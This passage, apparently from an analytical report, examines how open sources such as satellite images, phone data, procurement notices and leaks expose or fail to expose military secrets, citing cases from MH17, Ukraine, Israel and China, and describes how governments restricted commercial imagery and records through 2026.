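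The court also had evidence that no outsider could have found online. In intercepted calls, separatists discussed where the Buk should go, and records from phone masts showed their phones moving along its route. A protected witness had seen the launch. Investigators had recovered part of a Buk missile from the frame of a cockpit window and a fragment of its warhead from a crew member's body. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. They noted that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly proved to be forged or shown signs of tampering.

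Even with this evidence, the court could not establish what the launcher's crew had done, who gave the order to fire or why. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17 strong indications that Russian president decided on supplying Buk* (2023), the court found that the launcher had come from Russia, but the link to the 53rd Brigade remains a conclusion of the investigators. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for obstructing the investigations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). Russia still disputes this. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that Moscow hopes to use a case at the International Court of Justice to show that the investigators and courts were biased.

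### Traces people leave by accident

Unlike the people who filmed the Buk, soldiers who map their base by jogging with a fitness app usually do so unknowingly. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' recorded routes. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. The soldiers' routes stood out because few local people in these areas used the app. Governments and researchers already knew of some of the bases, but the map also showed the paths people used inside them and the roads between them. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred personnel in operational areas from using the location features on their devices.

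Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position and speed to avoid collisions. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals, and websites display them. Warships are exempt, and any crew can switch off the transponder, although analysts may notice that a ship has vanished from the map and look for it in satellite images. False signals are harder to deal with than missing ones. In June 2021, tracking sites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a webcam showed both in port in Odesa.

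Many phone apps share their users' locations with advertisers, and data brokers resell the data. The records carry no names, but a phone that is at one house at night and at an air base during the day is easy to link to a person. In 2024, journalists from Wired and two German news organizations examined a broker's free sample of more than three billion location records from phones in Germany. They could follow phones from American military sites to people's homes.

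The same data could help analysts tell whether a civilian biological institute also does weapons work, which was hard to determine for Soviet institutes. If phones from a vaccine institute regularly turn up at a weapons range, its staff probably do military work too. But a secret laboratory can make its staff leave their phones at home, and analysts may then mistake a busy building for an empty one.

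### What the Chinese military publishes when it buys AI

An army that wants to buy from private companies has to tell them what it needs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has used notices from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers to study Chinese military AI. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) began with 66,207 notices from April to November 2020, including 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts. They searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and got 523 results. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning", which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

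About a third of the AI contracts were for autonomous vehicles, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and reconnaissance. The study identified 273 suppliers, only 8 percent of which were on American export control or sanctions lists. That was probably its most useful result, because it gave officials the names of companies they had not been watching. The notices gave much less detail about the products, and the researchers often could not tell whether an "intelligent" vehicle could steer itself or was merely remote-controlled.

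Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The 343 contracts they could see would have cost about $82 million in total, based on the $240,000 average for those with a listed price. To get the larger figure, they applied the AI share of public contracts to the PLA's entire equipment budget of roughly $86 billion. They regarded the result as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But the method assumes that AI contracts cost as much as the average contract, so the estimate could be too high if they are cheaper.

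About a quarter of the notices were marked "confidential" or "secret", and Fedasiuk and colleagues had little information about many of those purchases. They thought the largest weapons programs were probably classified or missing from the collection.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They sorted the notices by keyword and, separately, had an OpenAI language model judge each one against a written definition of AI. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The definition covered data processing and hardware that might run AI, so the larger total does not show how much Chinese buying had grown since 2020.

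Almost three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the military. The number of awards rose by 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent), from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues took the increase as evidence that the PLA was buying more AI, but the PLA may also have published more of what it bought.

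The awards that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Because the study used no classified documents, McFaul and colleagues did not treat the awards as representative of all the PLA's AI purchases.

Requests for proposals contain more detail than awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. The PLA asked for tools to detect ships and submarines, generate fake videos and control more than 80 aircraft at once. None was for a major weapons system. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it received anything that worked.

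The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite them individually because they are sensitive. As a result, readers cannot check the quotations the way they could check the locations of China's silos. The findings have still entered the policy debate. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick used PLA procurement documents to support tighter restrictions on AI chips.

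### AI tools for sorting text and locating pictures

One person would need about a year and a half to read 9,000 requests at 20 minutes each. Probasco and colleagues had a language model translate them all and pull out the main facts, then reviewed a large subset by hand and checked the original Chinese. This greatly reduces the work of using a large public archive, although it cannot recover contracts that nobody published. The PLA wants similar tools, and some of its requests were for systems that would gather news and social media posts from around the world and predict unrest.

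AI models can also suggest where a photograph was taken. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs taken by its staff, and only three, all from OpenAI, did better than Google's image search. In a repeat test that August, a Google AI tool came first, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than the company's earlier models. The models' answers can also sound certain when the town is wrong. They are still useful because they give an investigator a place to start looking for landmarks in the photograph, such as a bend in the road or a row of trees.

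### Interception, leaks and encryption

Digital networks carry many people's messages over a few cables and servers, so an agency with access to one of them can copy traffic in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing how American and British agencies did this.

Snowden's leak also showed how vulnerable the agencies had become. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg needed months to photocopy a secret 7,000-page history of the Vietnam War. By 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, could copy hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic reports onto discs. Hackers can steal records remotely. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records from the background checks of 21.5 million people. China has had leaks too. In February 2024 somebody posted contracts and staff chats from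 I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign governments for China's security agencies. Analysts cannot count on such leaks, though, and the lack of one is poor evidence that a program does not exist.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read it. Someone who intercepts it may still learn who contacted whom, when and from where. If 20 scientists at a civilian institute start calling the same military office every week, the pattern suggests a connection even if nobody can decrypt the calls. Spies can also get around encryption by hacking a phone, where the messages are readable.

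In the MH17 case, the court had both the content of the separatists' calls and the records from the phone masts. If the separatists had encrypted their calls, the mast records would still have placed their phones along the launcher's route. But the judges would not have heard one commander tell another where to take the launcher, and that conversation was central to deciding who was guilty.

### Why spies are easier to identify

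Insiders exposed several of the secrets described earlier. Oleg Penkovskiy told the West that the missile gap was a hoax, and Vladimir Pasechnik revealed how civilian institutes fitted into the Soviet biological weapons program. Digital traces make such people, and the intelligence officers who meet them, easier to detect.

After CIA officers kidnapped an Egyptian cleric in Milan in 2003, Italian police identified many of them from mobile phone records, and courts convicted more than 20 Americans in their absence. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers. One of them had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from beside his agency's barracks to a Moscow airport. Bellingcat then searched a Russian car registration database and found 305 people who had registered vehicles at an address the agency used.

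False identities are also harder to maintain. A businessman of 40 with no old photographs or former colleagues online looks odd, and border officials who take fingerprints will notice if he returns under another name. People who spy on their own government are in more danger than the officers who recruit them. Between about 2010 and 2012, China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources, and a flaw in their online communication system may have helped to expose them.

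Digital technology also helps spies in some ways. Recruiters can use social media to find people with the right job and a grievance, and a source can carry out a whole archive on a small drive instead of photographing papers one by one. It isn't clear whether the technology helps spies more than it exposes them. But the danger to sources matters most for programs like the Soviet biological weapons program, which outsiders could hardly recognize without an insider's help. Digital traces may therefore help a government protect its smallest and best-hidden programs, even though they make an army's movements easier to follow.

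### How open sources compare with classified ones

Samuel Wilson, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated that 90 percent of intelligence comes from open sources. Such figures are hard to interpret because they don't measure how much each piece of information is worth. Pasechnik's account of his institute's purpose, for example, was worth more than a thousand newspaper articles on Soviet pharmaceutical research.

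Open sources can be fast, and anyone can publish the results without exposing an agent or a satellite's capabilities. American officials said within days that the missile that hit MH17 had come from separatist territory, but they released little of their evidence. Bellingcat published its pictures and explained each step, so skeptics could repeat the work. Open sources were also useful in this way when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine before the 2022 invasion.

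However, the MH17 case was unusually favorable because the separatists drove the launcher along a main road through several towns, mostly in daylight. The court found that the launcher had crossed from Russia the night before, but none of the six sightings that Bellingcat mapped shows that part of the journey. Intercepted calls helped fill the gap.

Investigators also depend on what people choose to post. Residents may be afraid to film soldiers, or may share only the pictures that help their own side. Hoaxes spread the same way as genuine pictures, and ten accounts that repeat one photograph are still only one piece of evidence. Investigators do better with sources that could not have copied each other, such as a photograph from a balcony and a record from a phone mast.

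Classified sources can be wrong too, as the bomber and missile gaps showed, and secrecy makes their mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. But a government can use agents or interception to pursue a particular question, while open-source investigators can use only what has become public. For the PLA's largest AI programs, these investigators have few photographs and probably no contract notices.

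## Surprises under constant observation

A former analyst writing for the Lowy Institute during Russia's buildup near Ukraine expected deception to become more difficult, "especially for equipment movements of any size", and hoped that exposure might prevent some wars. Russia then invaded with the army that outsiders had been watching. Since 2021, Hamas has also surprised Israel, Ukraine has twice surprised Russia, and China has surprised Western analysts with a weapon test and a chip-making machine. In some of these cases few outsiders saw the preparations, while in others officials saw them but drew the wrong conclusion.

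### An invasion in plain view

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that autumn. By February 2022, newspaper readers could follow the buildup. *OSINT Via Satellite*, an article in the space-industry newsletter Payload, describes commercial pictures of a new field hospital and of field tents about seven miles from the border, as well as radar images of forces moving forward under winter cloud. According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, NATO's secretary general used commercial images to contradict Russia's mid-February announcement that it was withdrawing.

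Washington also released secret intelligence. In January it exposed a Russian plan to stage an incident as a pretext for war, and on February 18 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

Many European officials still did not expect a full-scale war. In Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance*, a former vice president of Germany's foreign intelligence service says everyone could see the Russian troops, but most European agencies expected a limited operation. Ukraine's own government doubted the warnings almost until the invasion.

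For *Diplomacy at All Costs*, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) asked French officials how they had reasoned before Russia invaded Ukraine. Defense officials had held war games with civilian experts on Russia and Ukraine, who thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely because Russia would not be able to install a puppet government in Kyiv. The experts were right that Russia would fail, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew it. French diplomats thought the troops were there to extract concessions under the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals of 2014 and 2015. They thought subversion and economic pressure were much better ways to control Ukraine. The French were also suspicious of US warnings because of Washington's false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

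Russian officials repeatedly denied that they were planning an invasion, and many Russian soldiers learned of it only hours beforehand. The study's lead author therefore goes too far in saying that "Russia didn't hide its intentions", as quoted in a summary by the study's publisher, the Dutch research center HCSS.

For much of the buildup, Putin may not yet have made a final decision that he could hide. American intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that he decided only just before the attack, and that CIA reports in December and January had described him as uncommitted. If so, no satellite or spy could have discovered the decision earlier. An army assembled for a bluff looks much like one assembled for war, and a convincing bluff includes field hospitals too. Observers detected and identified the force almost perfectly, but the European governments misinterpreted it.

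### Warnings that Israel explained away

On October 7, 2023, several thousand attackers led by Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Gaza is only about 40 kilometers long, and Israel watched it with cameras, drones, sensors and wiretaps.

Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan more than a year earlier. According to a New York Times investigation that November, the document was about 40 pages long, and Israeli officials called it "Jericho Wall". It described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the fence, and fighters crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just spent a day rehearsing much of the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

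Some of the evidence was public. In September Hamas posted a video of its fighters blasting through a replica of a border gate and storming a mock Israeli town. Israeli officers saw such material as propaganda or as a sign of ambitions beyond Hamas's abilities, because they believed its leaders did not want a full-scale war. That belief also affected what intelligence Israel collected. Its signals unit had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which it considered a waste of effort.

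On the night before the attack, Israeli agencies noticed that fighters in Gaza were activating Israeli SIM cards. Commanders discussed this and other signs but did not put the border on full alert, partly because similar signs had come to nothing before. Suppose such signs appear one night a month and a real attack follows once in ten years. A commander who always ignores them will be right 119 times out of 120, but the one mistake may do far more harm than 119 false alarms would.

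### A small army and some ordinary trucks

On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week Ukraine's top commander said they controlled about 1,000 square kilometers. Ukraine had gathered the assault force in the neighboring Sumy region, where people expected a Russian attack, so the reinforcements looked defensive. Ukraine did not tell the United States about the plan in advance. Many of its own officers learned the real objective only a few days ahead, and many soldiers only the day before.

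The force was small compared with the Russian army of 2022, but the Russians still noticed it. Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and retired general, said that a report about a month earlier had warned of the preparations, and that the order from above was not to panic. The Guardian later described documents that Ukrainian troops said they had captured in Kursk. In them, Russian officers had warned of a cross-border attack for months, and by June they had named as a target the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine took in August. If the documents are genuine, Ukraine hid the timing and strength of the attack, but the Russian command failed to act on the warnings it had.

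The drone attack of June 1, 2025 gave Russia much less to notice. Over about 18 months, Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried close to several air bases. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out, some near a base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of them.

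Even satellite photos of every one of those trucks would not have helped Russia, because the trucks looked like thousands of others. To learn what they carried, Russian police would have had to open a cabin. But the bombers stood in the open, where anyone could find them in commercial satellite images. This transparency helped Ukraine choose targets, and afterward it helped outsiders count the wrecks and doubt Ukraine's figure.

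### The launch missing from the list

On July 27, 2021, China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glide vehicle most of the way around the world. Such a vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver as it descends. This one came down in China, roughly two dozen miles from its target. A weapon that arrives from orbit can approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars were built to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic.

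The US government observed the test but kept it secret. The public learned of it on October 16, when the Financial Times reported it. The newspaper also noted that the rocket's Chinese manufacturer had announced the 77th flight of that model on July 19 and the 79th on August 24, but never a 78th. Space enthusiasts suspected a secret launch, although they could not tell from the gap what the rocket had carried.

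China's foreign ministry said the country had tested a reusable spacecraft. Outsiders could not easily check this, because spacecraft and glide weapons both return through the atmosphere at great speed. General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, publicly called it a weapons test. Even so, the Financial Times reported that American experts were unsure how or why the vehicle had released an object in flight.

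American sensors detected the launch, but the extent of China's progress surprised American officials, because designers can do much of the work on such a weapon in laboratories and wind tunnels. Commercial satellites were little help to the public, because a flight of under two hours leaves nothing on the ground to photograph later. Governments therefore have much more control over news of a test than over news of a silo field.

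### A machine in a Shenzhen laboratory

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print finer circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and under American pressure the Netherlands has kept it from selling any to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

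Recruits received identity cards with false names and had to use those names with former colleagues. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the wider effort, kept its teams isolated from one another. Intermediary companies sometimes disguised who was buying parts. In April 2025, when the prototype was apparently already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

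Public evidence showed that China was trying to build an EUV machine, which nobody doubted. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight EUV patents in 18 months, and a state optics institute was offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries. But this evidence didn't show that a machine existed, which Reuters learned from insiders.

Outsiders have learned little about the prototype since. Van Gerven (2025) objected in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried, and that this is a long way from making chips. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary told ASML that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The company replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed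 for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The American suspicion might have come from a smuggled machine (ASML's largest models weigh 180 tons), from salvaged parts or from the Shenzhen prototype itself, and no published evidence shows which.

In the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies began to talk more openly. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, said that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that a Shanghai startup had shown a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred for ASML's commercial machines. South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suspected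 that such announcements were meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that export controls were futile, which would make them poor evidence about a machine that the government is trying to hide.

Even production can begin quietly. Potkin identified the maker of China's new DUV machines in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) as a state-owned company with about $1 billion in capital and no website. An anonymous source supplied the name, and corporate and recruitment records showed that the company shared an address with a known lithography startup. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that insiders told the Financial Times the main Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells such optics only to ASML. This reliance on German lenses is an important weakness that no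 picture of the factory could have revealed.

### What remains easy to hide

China's silo fields were large, outdoors and slow to build. Things that are small, indoors or brief are much easier to hide from satellites, and something that looks like an ordinary truck or military exercise can go unrecognized in full view.

These qualities don't protect a program from its own staff, which is why the Shenzhen laboratory used false names and the drone operation used unwitting drivers. The physicist David Robert Grimes published a simple model of this risk in 2016. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

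1 − *e*^(−*Npt*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals, and the lowest value was about four in a million. At that rate, 5,000 people would have an 11 percent chance of exposing a secret within six years. If managers divide the work so that only 500 people know anything important, the chance falls to about 1 percent. These figures are unreliable, because another of the scandals implied a rate dozens of times higher. But the model explains how a project with thousands of engineers can stay secret for years, because the risk depends on how many people know enough to expose the secret, and they may be a minority of the staff.

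### Does transparency favor the defender?

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, argued in 2021 that cheap sensors and drones were making defense dominant, because attackers have to move and anything that moves can be seen and hit. The war in Ukraine gave his argument some support. Russia had months to watch Ukraine prepare its 2023 counteroffensive, which soon stalled in minefields. That November, Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top commander, wrote that each side could see everything the other was doing, which had helped produce a stalemate.

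The opposing argument appears in the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which found that American officials had plenty of relevant signals before the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the many irrelevant ones. More sensors produce more of both. Software can now sort much of the material, but sorting would not have helped the Israeli colonel, who had the right document and did not believe it.

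Abundant data also gives a deceiver more ways to reach the enemy. Barton Whaley, who studied Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, concluded that the Germans had succeeded less by hiding their troops than by suggesting a false reason for them, that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack. In the late summer of 2022, Ukraine talked openly about an offensive in the south and did attack there. The plan depended on Russia seeing the southern preparations. Russia moved troops to meet the offensive, and Ukraine then broke through the weakened Russian lines near Kharkiv, in the northeast.

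Both armies also build decoys. Ukraine has used wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw Russian cruise missiles, and the captured Kursk documents reportedly include orders for dummy tanks and mannequins. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways. A painted bomber casts no shadow and gives no radar echo, so an analyst with several good images can rule it out. A solid copy with a metal skin and a heater is harder to rule out, especially for a drone pilot who has a minute to decide whether to strike and may not have other images to check.

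Hammes's argument holds up best for large, sustained offensives. Ukraine surprised Russia at Kursk, but once Russia had located the force, it brought up reinforcements and had retaken nearly all the ground by the spring of 2025. A raid that needs to succeed only once, like the attack on the bombers, does its damage before the defender can respond. Transparency also does not help a defender who has already ruled out what the enemy is planning.

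### The cases that nobody has recorded

All these secrets are known because the people keeping them finally attacked or because somebody talked. A program whose staff have kept quiet is missing from the record, so a list of exposed secrets makes concealment look harder than it is. Grimes's estimate has the same flaw, since the three scandals it relies on all came to light. The record also has the opposite bias, because historians may never count attacks that governments called off after rivals noticed the preparations.

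Ecologists have a partial remedy for a similar problem, estimating the number of fish in a lake from those they catch. If one search finds *a* items, an independent search finds *b*, and *m* items turn up in both, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. Suppose satellites find 20 secret sites in a country, defectors name 15, and ten appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, and since the lists contain 25 different sites, about five remain unknown. But the method assumes that every site has the same chance of being found. Both searches will miss a laboratory that looks like an office building and whose staff keep its secret, and the estimate will not account for it.

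## How governments close open sources

Most open sources depend on someone's permission. A satellite company needs a license and paying customers, a foreign researcher needs an account with a Chinese database, and an inspector needs a treaty. Since 2020 governments have withdrawn a good deal of this access, and forged images have made it harder to trust the sources that remain.

### A request from the biggest customer

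Under the licenses that American satellite imaging companies need, the government can limit what they collect or distribute when national security or foreign policy is at stake. This power is known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that officials have never formally used it. Since 2020, the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. The rules also state that foreign satellites can collect much of the same data.

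Washington has usually relied on other means. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country taken by Ikonos, Space Imaging's satellite with one-meter resolution. The head of Reporters Without Borders called the contract "disguised censorship", according to RCFP, an American press freedom group. Companies have also withheld images during other governments' wars. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023) describes how several did so after the New York Times used their pictures to report the positions of Israeli tanks.

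An informal request, without any threat, can be enough because the government is the main customer of satellite imagery companies. Some operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from US defense and intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times finding cited in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). Suppose such a company would lose 5 percent of its revenue by withholding pictures of a war from everyone else. Refusing the request makes financial sense only if the chance of losing the government's business as a result is below about 8 percent (5/59).

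### Ukraine loses access, March 2025

In early March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then suspended Ukrainian accounts on its online service for sharing commercial images with allies. Maxar, which supplied many of the images, said the decision was the government's. Washington lifted the pause on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

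The US government had paid for these images and cut off only Ukraine's access to them. Companies could still sell pictures of Ukraine, and Ukraine could still buy images from other suppliers, such as the Finnish radar satellite company ICEYE. But the episode alarmed other governments that relied on American suppliers. CJR reports that companies like Maxar, since renamed Vantor, then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data.

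### The Middle East goes dark, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Within days, journalists were using commercial images to report damage at American bases in the Gulf. The journalists also used the images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed that the United States was responsible.

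On March 6 Planet, which photographs most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf states by four days. The delay did not yet cover Iran, according to Space War. Five days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases. A spokesperson said that no government had required the delay and that "it is Planet's decision", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

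On April 4 Planet gave a different reason. It said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). Planet backdated the hold to March 9 and promised exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Vantor also limited access, but denied that the government had explicitly asked it to. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) notes that Vantor had long refused to distribute pictures of American or allied bases. Both accounts could be true, since officials have less need to ask a company that already withholds what they want hidden.

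The National Security Council did not respond to CJR's questions, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. According to Рудич, intelligence officials had confirmed only that they give companies guidance on sensitive areas. Рудич also lists gaps in images of Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California.

Officials also tried to influence how companies described their pictures. Space Force guidance leaked to the journalist Ken Klippenstein warned companies against phrases such as "Target destroyed" and recommended describing a largely collapsed building covered in debris instead. The advice is partly sound, because a photograph rarely proves that a facility has stopped working, but it also leaves the government that ordered a strike to judge whether the strike succeeded.

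Planet's satellites kept photographing the region throughout. The company downloaded and stored the pictures but used software to hide them from customers (SatNews, 2026). In early July, Planet restored about 250,000 images taken since March 9. They showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026).

This did not end the restrictions. The United States resumed its attacks on July 7. In late November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that limits imposed at Washington's request also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Some members of Congress want firmer control. In July, the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill that would let the government stop companies from sharing "sensitive imagery" with the public, according to Payload's *Intel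 Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*.

### Protecting troops or avoiding embarrassment

The official concern was that Iran would use the satellite images to attack American forces. An expert quoted in the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* thought the images would help Iran choose targets and judge whether its strikes had worked. A delay of a few days removes most of the targeting risk, at least for ships and aircraft, which soon move. Damage assessment is a better argument for a longer delay, because an image of a wrecked radar remains useful until someone repairs or replaces the radar.

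Neither argument justifies an indefinite hold very well. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem and guessed that what the images revealed had embarrassed the government. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' pictures. Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies, including MizarVision, which had published images of American military activity, and Earth Eye, which according to The Space Review had supplied Iran.

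*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a New York Times opinion video from November 11 in which Ollie Ballinger argued that the restrictions make it harder to investigate possible war crimes, follow Iran's nuclear program and assess what refugees need. Free European images can show that a neighborhood in Gaza has been flattened, but investigators need sharper ones to tell what the buildings were and which weapons hit them.

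The government probably had both motives, and their importance changed over time. Protecting troops is a convincing reason for the delays in March, but much less so for an April hold on pictures that were already a month old, especially when Iran could get fresh ones elsewhere.

### Buying from somebody else

Journalists turned to European and Asian companies for satellite images. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* quotes one supplier who called the American cutoff "a shock for everybody". Planet's pictures from March showed bombed tunnel entrances at one Iranian missile base. Weeks later, images from the French company Airbus showed new entrances and a repaved road, according to The Jerusalem Post.

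These substitutes are better for checking a known site than for searching whole regions. Analysts had used Planet's daily images for that kind of wide search when they looked for the Chinese silos. The European Union's Sentinel satellites also cover wide areas, and their images are free, but the sharpest have a resolution of only 10 meters.

European suppliers are not fully independent of Washington either. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman, at the request of the United States. The coordinates in its annex enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of sea, so the order was probably meant to protect ships. Two weeks later, the Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of the decision void, without mentioning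 whether the delay had ended.

Chinese companies are the hardest for Washington to influence. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). But Chinese companies are unlikely to publish pictures of China's own silos, and American sanctions make it risky to buy from some of them. American and Chinese companies can still partly fill each other's gaps by publishing pictures of the other country's bases, provided that customers can buy from both.

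### Records that disappear

In March 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, told universities abroad that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks from April 1, citing new rules on sending data out of the country. Services that compile Chinese company registrations and shareholdings also restricted foreign users. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had acted partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used public Chinese records to study military technology.

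Researchers who publish a finding based on Chinese public records can lose their source, because officials learn which records to close. Officials can remove a contract notice with almost no effort, while a finished silo field is hard to hide.

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures and its usual breakdown of federal spending. It withdrew oil production figures in 2023 and monthly birth and death figures in 2025.

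Outsiders could reconstruct some of this information. A machine that Germany sells to Russia also appears in German export records, although a shipment through a third country is harder to trace. The independent Russian outlets Mediazona and Meduza estimated from inheritance cases that about 47,000 Russian soldiers had died by the end of May 2023. Such methods work only where an activity leaves a second record that the government has not closed. A contract between the PLA and a Chinese supplier may leave no second record that a foreigner can read. Companies can also close records, for example when data center developers have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements.

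### The end of agreed transparency

Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal eventually became a treaty, which took effect in 2002. Its more than 30 members could fly unarmed planes over one another's territory at short notice and photograph it at a resolution of up to 30 centimeters. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021.

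The United States could already get most of what the flights showed from its own satellites. Smaller members lost more, because the treaty had given them a right to images of Russia without relying on a company or an ally. They can now buy images as sharp as those from the flights, but suppliers can quickly withhold them, as happened in 2026.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

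| Measure | When it stopped | What satellites can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 on-site inspections a year, some with warhead counts | March 2020, during the pandemic; Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 | Almost nothing inside a building or nose cone |
| Twice-yearly data on the number, type and location of missiles, launchers and bombers | Early 2023 | Most counts of silos, submarines and bombers, but not of stored missiles |
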